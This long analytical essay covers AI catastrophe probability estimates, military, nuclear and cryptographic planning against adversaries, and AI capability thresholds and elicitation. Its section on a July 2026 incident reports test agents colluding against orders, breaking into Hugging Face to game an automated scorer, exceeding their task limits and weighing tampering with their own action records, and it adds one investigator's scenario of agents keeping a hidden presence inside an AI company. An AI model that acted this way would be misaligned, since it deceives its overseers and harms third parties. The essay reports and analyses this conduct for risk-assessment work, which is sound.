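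A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog shows how he arrived at his number. He multiplies the chances that each of five possible safeguards fails. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, restates them as follows, with each estimate assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed:

- a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds AI capable of seizing power
- a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes such systems safe enough
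- a 70 per cent chance that researchers find other methods that do
- a 60 per cent chance that people catch dangerous behaviour in time and ban the systems
- a 20 per cent chance that AI can't defeat humanity

The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog calls this risk insane, though it makes him an optimist among people who study the subject.

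The same sum can show which estimates matter most. The table replaces his figures with complete pessimism, a step or two at a time.

| What the reader becomes certain of | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original estimates) | 2.6% |
| Someone will build such systems | 2.9% |
| They could defeat humanity | 3.2% |
| People won't catch and ban them in time | 6.5% |
| Ordinary training won't make them safe | 8.6% |
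| Neither ordinary training nor other methods will | 28.8% |

Bentham's Bulldog and Yudkowsky differ on the risk mostly because they disagree about alignment, meaning whether developers can give AI the goals they intend. Certainty that alignment will fail would multiply Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the risk by 11. A perfect proof that a superintelligence could defeat humanity would multiply it by only 1.25, because Bentham's Bulldog already thinks this very likely. More arguments about nanotechnology or computing speed would therefore do little to narrow the gap. To reach 99.5 per cent by multiplying five probabilities, they would need to average about 99.9 per cent each.

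Harms objects to the whole method, which people at MIRI call the multiple-stage fallacy, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. The same method can also make an event look likely. If humanity had to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, a modest-sounding 99 per cent chance of survival each year would imply a 63 per cent total risk of extinction.

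Harms also thinks that people don't adjust their later estimates enough when they suppose that an earlier step has gone wrong. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and a better method would each have a 90 per cent chance of working. If alignment is hard, each would have a 25 per cent chance. Before any attempt, each has a 36 per cent chance of failing. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the better method's chance of failing rises to 64 per cent. The chance that both fail is therefore 23 per cent, not the 13 per cent that comes from multiplying 0.36 by 0.36. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he took this into account. Harms isn't convinced, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell who is right.

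The chain leaves out other routes to disaster. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, a risk that Bentham's Bulldog puts at 8 per cent and counts separately. One hostile system might hold humanity hostage even if all the others were friendly, or people might gradually hand over control to keep up with their competitors. Harms adds that the chain's first step doesn't count against the book, whose thesis is about what happens *if* someone builds a superintelligence.

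Harms disagrees with Bentham's Bulldog mainly about present-day AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that models like Anthropic's Claude are already aligned, and that the danger is that later ones won't be. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He expects training based on human approval to reward a model for telling people what they want to hear. He argues that an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

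### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' actions and written reasoning.

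Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and less to steal answers. When they considered tampering with records of their actions, the reasoning that the investigators saw was always about fooling the scorer, never people.

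The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help other agents. This is evidence against relying on a model's moral understanding, which Thorstad does when he cites GPT-4o's answer. It doesn't establish his third claim, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, not lasting control over anyone.

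The incident partly fits instrumental convergence. Information, access and freedom from checks were all useful for getting a good score, and the agents pursued them. But a forecaster who expected each agent to protect itself first would have been wrong, because some agents risked failing their own tasks, and several ended their runs early, to get information for the others. This behaviour makes more sense if the agents cared about the group's success.

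A month before the incident, METR (2026) had reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The attack was far larger than earlier cases of cheating, but the investigators describe the same kind of motives METR had already seen.

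Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She feels that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that another jump of this size in ambition, cooperation and deception could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. Cotra and the commenter agree about what happened in July but differ about whether the same tendencies would grow into a plan to keep power.

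One case can prove that a kind of behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. The 700 participants are statistically closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, because most of them probably ran on the same model and they read one another's messages.

The case is also stronger evidence on some questions than on others. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50 per cent chance that agents trained in this way would often break rules to get a good score, and that an incident like this was four times as likely if that were true as if it were false. Her estimate should rise to 80 per cent. Suppose she also thought there was a 20 per cent chance that such agents would seek lasting power, and that the incident was only 1.25 times as likely if they would. That estimate should rise to 24 per cent.

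Before the investigation, Cotra assumed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. She studies AI risk professionally and already knew what the agents had attacked, but she was wrong about their motive. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their motives. A forecaster would need answers to all three questions before using the incident to estimate what a more capable system would try.

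## How do defence, nuclear safety and cryptography plan for adversaries they cannot predict?

Military planners, nuclear regulators and cryptographers must prepare for opponents whose aims and plans they may never learn. Military planners list what an enemy could do. Nuclear regulators specify the strongest attack a power plant must withstand. Cryptographers assume limits on an attacker's computing power or access, but allow that the attacker may be cleverer than they are.

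### Capabilities and intentions

American intelligence officers once estimated what the enemy was trying to achieve, then deduced what it would do. According to Harold Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, the army changed this doctrine after the First World War because it involved too much guesswork. An instructor at the army's staff school liked to cite the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. Even an officer who had correctly guessed Kluck's intentions in the morning could have been wrong by the afternoon.

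Under the new doctrine, officers listed the enemy's capabilities, meaning the courses of action the enemy was physically able to take that would affect their own side's mission. The commander then had to compare each of his possible plans with every item on the list. The historian Abbot Smith, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), distinguished estimating capabilities from "prophecy". Such estimates still take judgement and luck, but he thought people could teach the job and improve its techniques.

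Smith called what an enemy can do without interference its gross capability, and what it can do against opposition its net capability. "China can support 150,000 troops in Indochina" is a claim about gross capability, and "Israel's army can defeat any of its immediate neighbours" is about net capability. He complained that official estimates often left this unclear, for example by stating that Soviet forces could overrun Europe without specifying whether anyone would resist. Kehm disliked the idea of a gross capability because the Soviet Union could do almost anything if nobody opposed it, and he thought every claim about capability should state the circumstances. Likewise, the claim that a superintelligence could shut down a power grid means little unless we know how well the grid is defended.

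Nobody can list everything an enemy could do, so Smith allowed analysts to leave out capabilities that were unimportant or improbable. Britain could have conquered Iceland, for example, but he knew of no British purpose this would have served. Analysts therefore still had to consider intentions when they shortened the list. Smith advised them to reject "many as improbable but none as impossible", because few people had foreseen that Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, would turn against Stalin.

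Kehm wanted estimates to discuss an enemy's intentions openly, in a separate paragraph that gave the evidence. He pointed out that Japanese soldiers in the Second World War were so determined to fight to the death that many of their other physical options hardly mattered. But planners who know little about an enemy often have only its capabilities to work from. The Marine Corps' *Intelligence* tells marines who have no time to study an unfamiliar opponent to rely mainly on known facts and likely capabilities.

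### The most likely and the most dangerous course of action

Military staffs now often describe two enemy courses of action in detail, the most likely and the most dangerous. This is a compromise, because they rarely have time to plan against every course of action they have listed.

Suppose an enemy can attack a town by four routes. There is a 50 per cent chance that it will use the main road and a 10 per cent chance that it will cross the river at night, which would do the most damage. The other two routes have a 20 per cent chance each. Planners who prepare only for the road and the river have a 40 per cent chance of facing an attack they have no plan for.

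Baillergeon and Sutherland (2007) make this criticism in *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield (Pt. 2)*. They accept the shortcut when time is short, but warn that officers who start with it discard the enemy's other options. Under the American joint manual *JP 2-01.3*, staffs identify the full set of enemy courses of action before they rank them.

Planning only for the most dangerous course is also risky. Kehm quotes an officer who taught his men to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm considers this a return to guessing intentions, because it assumes the enemy will do its worst.

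The probabilities also depend on what the defenders do. If the enemy learns that they are guarding only the road and the river, it has good reason to choose another route. A careless enemy might never learn this, but a more capable one probably would, so the defenders' original estimates would be least reliable against the enemy they most need to stop.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States.

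American intelligence agencies had very little evidence about Soviet missile production. A 1968 review in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970) says they would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. In December 1957, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In early 1960, they forecast the number it probably would have, which was 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

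The armed services disagreed about the number. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, report that in another 1960 estimate the air force forecast about 200 and the army and navy about 50. They note that each service expected the Soviet threat to affect its share of the defence budget.

New evidence, much of it from satellite photographs, then quickly changed the estimate. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the agencies' revised figure from September 1961 as 10 to 25 launchers. The air force dissented and put the number at about 50. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

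| Estimate for about mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957, what the Soviet Union could have | 500 |
| Early 1960, what it probably would have | 140–200 |
| 1960, air force | About 200 |
| 1960, army and navy | About 50 |
| September 1961, revised estimate | 10–25 |
| First-generation launchers deployed, by the later estimate | 4 |

Part of the public alarm came from reading "could" as "will". Defense Secretary Thomas Gates tried to correct this mistake in January 1960. Officials had said that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States, and Gates explained that they had meant what it "could produce", not what it would (US Senate, *Investigation of Key Aspects of Space, Missiles and Other Defense Programs*, 1960). *The Missile Gap* (Rovere, 1960) reported that people misread his remarks that month as meaning that the CIA had somehow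 learned that Soviet production was unimpressive.

But the agencies' own forecast of what the Soviet Union would do was also 35 to 50 times too high. According to the CIA review, they expected a large force because the Soviet Union seemed able to build one and had good strategic reasons to want it. This reasoning left out the possibility that Soviet leaders would wait for a better missile. By September 1961, the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had decided to do so in about 1958, and that the first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely. The figure of 500 may therefore have been wrong even as an estimate of capability.

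The agencies had also reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile bases didn't show that there were none. Whether this is right depends on how thoroughly they had looked. Suppose there were 20 bases with eight launchers each, scattered at random. If photographs covered a tenth of the likely area, analysts would find five or fewer bases 99 per cent of the time, so a count that low would be very weak evidence against there being 20. If photographs covered half the area, analysts would find five or fewer only 2 per cent of the time. In September 1961, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas and knew of five confirmed or possible sites.

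Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, argued that overpreparing would cost only money, while underpreparing could cost the country its existence. If preparation costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p, it is worth the cost when

p × L > C.

If an attack would cause a loss a thousand times the cost of preparing for it, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough to justify preparing. This is a good argument for preparing against unlikely attacks, but planners can imagine far more threats than a country can afford to prepare for, so they still need to estimate probabilities. Besides wasting money, overpreparing can increase the danger if it leads the other side to build more weapons.

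Gates told the US Senate that the United States didn't need to match the Soviet Union missile for missile, only to have enough surviving weapons to make an attack suicidal. He judged that US forces met this standard under both the old and new estimates of Soviet missile numbers. If he was right, the plan didn't depend on knowing how many missiles the Soviets had.

### The design basis threat

Because a power company can't be expected to defeat an army, nuclear regulators define a design basis threat, which specifies how many attackers a plant must be able to withstand and what training, weapons, vehicles and inside help they have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline of this threat but keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

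Before 2001, the outline described several well-trained attackers who had automatic weapons and explosives and might have help from an employee. The NRC had added a vehicle bomb in 1994, after terrorists used one at the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a car into the Three Mile Island plant. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men in four coordinated teams hijacked airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people.

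The NRC ordered plants to tighten security in February 2002. In April 2003 it strengthened the design basis threat and gave plants until October 2004 to comply. The version it wrote into its regulations in 2007 covers attacks by several teams, attacks from the water and cyberattacks. It doesn't cover a deliberate airliner crash, the method the September 11 hijackers had used, because the NRC considered the government responsible for stopping one. The NRC did require plants to prepare for the large fires and explosions a crash could cause, and in 2009 it told designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an impact.

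The NRC limits the design basis threat to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and relies on the police and the military for anything stronger. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it means that the design basis threat is not an estimate of the strongest possible attacker and depends partly on the defenders' abilities and budgets. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the NRC had removed some weapons from its staff's proposals after the industry objected.

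Inspectors test the guards with mock attacks. In the 1990s, these exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. A plant that passes has shown that its guards can defeat an attack of about the specified size, but has not shown that they can defeat a larger one. No terrorist group has mounted a full armed assault on an American nuclear plant, so there is little evidence about whether the NRC has set the limit high enough.

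### When a wave exceeded the assumed maximum

Engineers also choose a design basis for natural hazards. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966, it assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. It later raised this figure, but not by enough.

| Fukushima Daiichi | Height above sea level |
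|---|---|
| Assumed maximum in 1966 | 3.1 m |
| Assumed maximum in 2002 | 5.7 m |
| Assumed maximum in 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Ground around the four oldest reactors | 10 m |
| Highest flood in a 2008 trial calculation | 15.7 m |
| Flood on 11 March 2011 | About 14–15 m |

The 2008 calculation assumed a large earthquake off the Fukushima coast. TEPCO's managers asked for more research instead of building defences against such a flood. When the tsunami came three years later, it flooded emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and only one of the plant's generators kept supplying electricity. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

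The damage rose sharply once the water was high enough to reach the main buildings. A nine-metre wave would have stayed below them, while a 14-metre wave disabled many safety systems at once. Having several generators gave little protection because most were vulnerable to the same flood. Similarly, having many plans doesn't help an adversary much if they all depend on the same fact.

If a wave large enough to flood the plant had a one in 1,000 chance of coming in any year, the chance of at least one such wave during the oldest reactor's 40 years of commercial operation would have been about 4 per cent.

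The Onagawa plant, further north and closer to the earthquake, survived a wave of about 13 metres. Its planners had also forecast poorly, originally expecting waves of only about three metres, but they left a much larger margin for error by building the plant 14.8 metres above the sea. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the water stopped just short of the main buildings.

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the reactors no matter what had disabled the permanent equipment. The plants then depended less on predicting the cause of an emergency. But unlike a tsunami, a human attacker who learned what a plant was prepared for could adapt by bringing more people or destroying the portable pumps first.

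### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

The NRC keeps the details of its design basis threat secret so that attackers can't plan around them. Cryptographers try not to depend on this kind of secrecy. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key, the secret setting that the sender and receiver share. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because people can change a key in minutes, while replacing every copy of a machine might take years.

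German forces followed part of this advice with Enigma, their main cipher machine in the Second World War. They knew that the enemy might capture a machine, so they relied on keeping its settings secret. A common version had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings. But Enigma never turned a letter into itself, and its operators often sent predictable phrases, so Allied codebreakers could rule out enormous numbers of settings at once. By trusting the number of settings, the Germans had in effect assumed that the codebreakers wouldn't be clever enough to find such a shortcut.

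Modern cryptographers try to avoid this assumption by defining security against every method of attack within stated limits. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages of the same length, the defender encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker limited to t steps of computation can guess correctly with a probability above

1/2 + ε,

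where ε is a very small number. The definition also states what access the attacker has, such as whether it can obtain other messages encrypted with the same key. It therefore sets an upper bound on the attacker's success.

Proving that a practical cipher meets the definition is much harder. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested 10¹⁸ per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. That rules out trying every key, but cryptographers haven't proved that no faster method exists. For many systems, they prove instead that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard.

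That belief can be wrong. In 1977, the inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption system, published a message that readers could decipher by finding the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. One of the inventors estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers deciphered the message in 1994 after about eight months, using better methods and about 1,600 computers. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting messages against future quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core, even though cryptographers had studied its underlying idea for more than a decade.

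### A cipher that no intelligence can break

A one-time pad doesn't depend on any problem being hard. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender adds each letter m of the message to the matching letter k of the key, and subtracts 26 if the total is 26 or more:

c = (m + k) mod 26.

If the message is HOLD and the key is XQBM, the encrypted text is EEMP. The receiver subtracts the key to recover HOLD. Trying every possible key doesn't help someone who intercepts EEMP.

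| Key tried on EEMP | Result |
|---|---|
| XQBM | HOLD |
| ZTIL | FLEE |
| IEEW | WAIT |

Each of the 456,976 four-letter messages corresponds to exactly one key, and all the keys were equally likely. Every message therefore had the same chance of producing EEMP, so seeing EEMP gives no reason to prefer one to another:

P(message, given the encrypted text) = P(message).

If an interceptor thinks the message HOLD is 70 per cent likely before seeing text encrypted with a one-time pad, it is still 70 per cent likely afterwards. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. It holds even against an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power, because the encrypted text contains no information about which message the sender chose. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. This makes one-time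 pads cumbersome, because people must first deliver a secret key as long as everything they want to send.

The proof assumes that nobody reuses a key. If someone encrypts two messages with the same key, an interceptor can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages, from which a good codebreaker can often work out both. In 1942, the makers of Soviet one-time pads printed thousands of duplicate pages. American codebreakers eventually read all or part of nearly 3,000 messages, some of which helped expose Soviet spies.

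The proof also assumes that the attacker sees only the encrypted text. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories found that a machine they supplied for one-time encryption gave off electrical signals. From a building about 25 metres away, they recorded the signals for an hour and recovered about 75 per cent of the original text, even though the cipher itself was sound.

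Secrecy doesn't prevent tampering either. Even without knowing the key in advance, an attacker who knows that EEMP stands for HOLD can replace it with CBFQ, which the receiver will decrypt as FLEE.

### How the three limits compare

| | Defence | Nuclear safety | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| What planners limit | The enemy's forces and options | The size and type of attack or natural hazard | The attacker's computing power and access |
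| Cost of a limit set too low | Surprise or defeat | A release of radiation | Exposed secrets |
| Cost of a limit set too high | Wasted money and perhaps an arms race | Expensive guards, walls and backup equipment | Slow or awkward systems that people misuse |
| Assumption most at risk from a more capable adversary | Planners have listed the options that matter | The attack stays within the specified size and type | The mathematical problem is hard and there is no other access |

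Cryptographers can make the strongest claim about a cleverer opponent because a cipher has a narrow and precisely defined task. Nobody can list every way to attack a country or a power station. Planners can reduce the number of ways in, for example by disconnecting control systems from the internet, but they can't assume a more capable adversary will use only the ones they know about.

Failures are also easier to notice in some fields than in others. The wave at Fukushima clearly exceeded the assumed maximum, and regulators around the world changed their rules. German forces used Enigma until the end of the war without realising how many of their messages the Allies were reading, because the codebreakers carefully hid their success. A planner who has underestimated a capable adversary may likewise see no sign of the error, and could mistake that for evidence that the assumed limit on the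 adversary's abilities is correct.

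## How are capability bounds used in AI risk assessment?

Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards before they release a model or continue training it. A nuclear regulator chooses its design basis threat and then tests the guards against it, whereas an AI company may be building the adversary itself and has to find out how capable its model is, mainly by testing it.

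### A test score is a minimum

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. Testers choose the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation. They may also test a version with less safety training, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company used such a version to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

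A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability, just as one working strategy sets a lower bound on what an agent could achieve. A better test set-up can raise this bound, but a poor one doesn't lower it.

The bound holds only if the model succeeded through its own ability, and not by cheating, by luck or because it saw the answers in training, which is known as contamination. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

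Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much elicitation can matter. In this test, a model has to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

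With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap between the harnesses is just as clear when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
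|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The higher score is the better measure of what Astra can do. Mixing the two causes mistakes, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects one in its own coverage. TNW and others had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness.

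OpenAI had already complained about that earlier score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The company had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

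An analyst who took 13.3 per cent as Sol's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly three. The score was still a valid lower bound, but a weak one. Astra's near-perfect score also has limited meaning, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence comparable to a person's.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

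METR measures a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the testing procedure. Testers first try out tools and settings on a small set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, which is kept separate so that they don't fit the set-up to the tasks that count. Reviewers also look for cheating and check whether the model had enough computation to finish.

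METR then fits a curve to the results. If h is the time horizon, the predicted chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends well below 16 hours because it accounts for the limited sample of tasks, which might happen to suit the model or not. METR added "at least" because its suite has too few long tasks to measure a higher value, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

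Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of 16-hour tasks, the longest available. Its horizon is 24 hours if β is 1 and 36 hours if β is 0.5. Testers would have to guess how success falls on longer tasks, because they have none to test.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse when someone judges their work as a whole. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can do work that takes an experienced employee 16 hours.

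### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A lower bound on a model's capabilities can show that the model is dangerous, but a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something needs an upper bound.

Developers can present this argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release. A safety case that relies on the model's weakness is called an inability argument.

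Testers can't try every way of using a model, so they often look for a step that every route to a given harm requires. If the model can't do that step even with good elicitation, they can conclude that it can't cause the harm by itself. For example, if every way of making a certain weapon requires someone to diagnose failed experiments, a model that can't diagnose them can't replace the person who does. The argument fails if some route avoids that step, or if a better set-up would have let the model do it.

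Developers try to make the second kind of failure less likely by working harder on elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of company policies, found that they included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities during training, before release and afterwards. A forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, summarises OpenAI's first such policy. The company planned to train models specifically for dangerous tasks before testing them, and to repeat the tests at least every time effective training compute doubled.

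A company's testers have a few weeks to find out what a model can do, while its customers may have years. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older discussion on LessWrong, includes the argument that no small team can find everything internet users will find after release, and that companies should set their thresholds accordingly. For example, a company that considers a score of 60 per cent dangerous might leave a margin by adding safeguards at 40 per cent.

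The right margin depends on how far the score could rise with better elicitation. At high reasoning effort, the change of harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 45 points, so a 20-point margin would have been far too small. Scores on other tests may be less sensitive to the set-up. A company can estimate the effect by trying several set-ups, but it can only try the ones it has thought of.

Suppose tests show that a model's ability is at least L, and there is a convincing argument that it is below U. If neither more testing nor a margin settles whether the model has reached the threshold, a company can act as though it has.

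| Where the threshold lies | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|
| At or below L | The model has reached it |
| Above L but below U | The company can't rule it out |
| At or above U | The model has not reached it |

Anthropic faced the middle case in 2025. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give people enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards, the next level up. It released the model with those safeguards.

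### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's descriptions of Astra in August and September 2026 show a company moving from the middle row of the table to the top one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
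- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of tests and expert opinions. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra did meet it.

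The August statement means the company had lost confidence in an upper bound. The September statement is a lower bound, and OpenAI supported it with examples. In the test built from recent flaws, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Experts also gave it a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

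These examples are strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software. They don't by themselves show that it can attack "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires, so OpenAI also had to generalise from the systems it tested.

On 7 August, before the second finding, OpenAI began pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. If it had waited for proof, that work could have continued for another 25 days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the precaution led to substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident in July.

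### Two findings about one model

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

For CB-1, treating the model as dangerous is enough to justify the safeguards, so Anthropic doesn't have to prove that anyone could build a weapon with it. The CB-2 finding is harder to support because it claims that the model lacks a capability. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. It believes these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for other recent models.

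The two findings have become harder to distinguish. *Claude Fable 5*, a transcription of a June 2026 Anthropic system card, covers an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic has also reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to substitute for the world's leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old description and not the new one, so readers can't compare findings from before and after the change without checking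 which wording applied.

Outsiders have limited means of checking the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that the result depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May 2026.

Judging a new model by its similarity to an earlier one saves work, but small gains in capability can add up over successive models. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted that a model similar to one below a threshold should also count as below it. He was unhappy, though, that models now do so well on Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, which leaves the company relying on impressions. If each new model were 5 per cent more capable than the last, and was judged to be below the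 threshold because the difference was small, the tenth new model would be 63 per cent more capable than the one Anthropic examined against the threshold.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, reports that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. An overall judgement can include evidence that no single test captures, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

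### Adding propensity

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is weak, and must base the case for release on safeguards and the model's propensity. OpenAI's September statement on Astra included propensity tests alongside evidence of capability.

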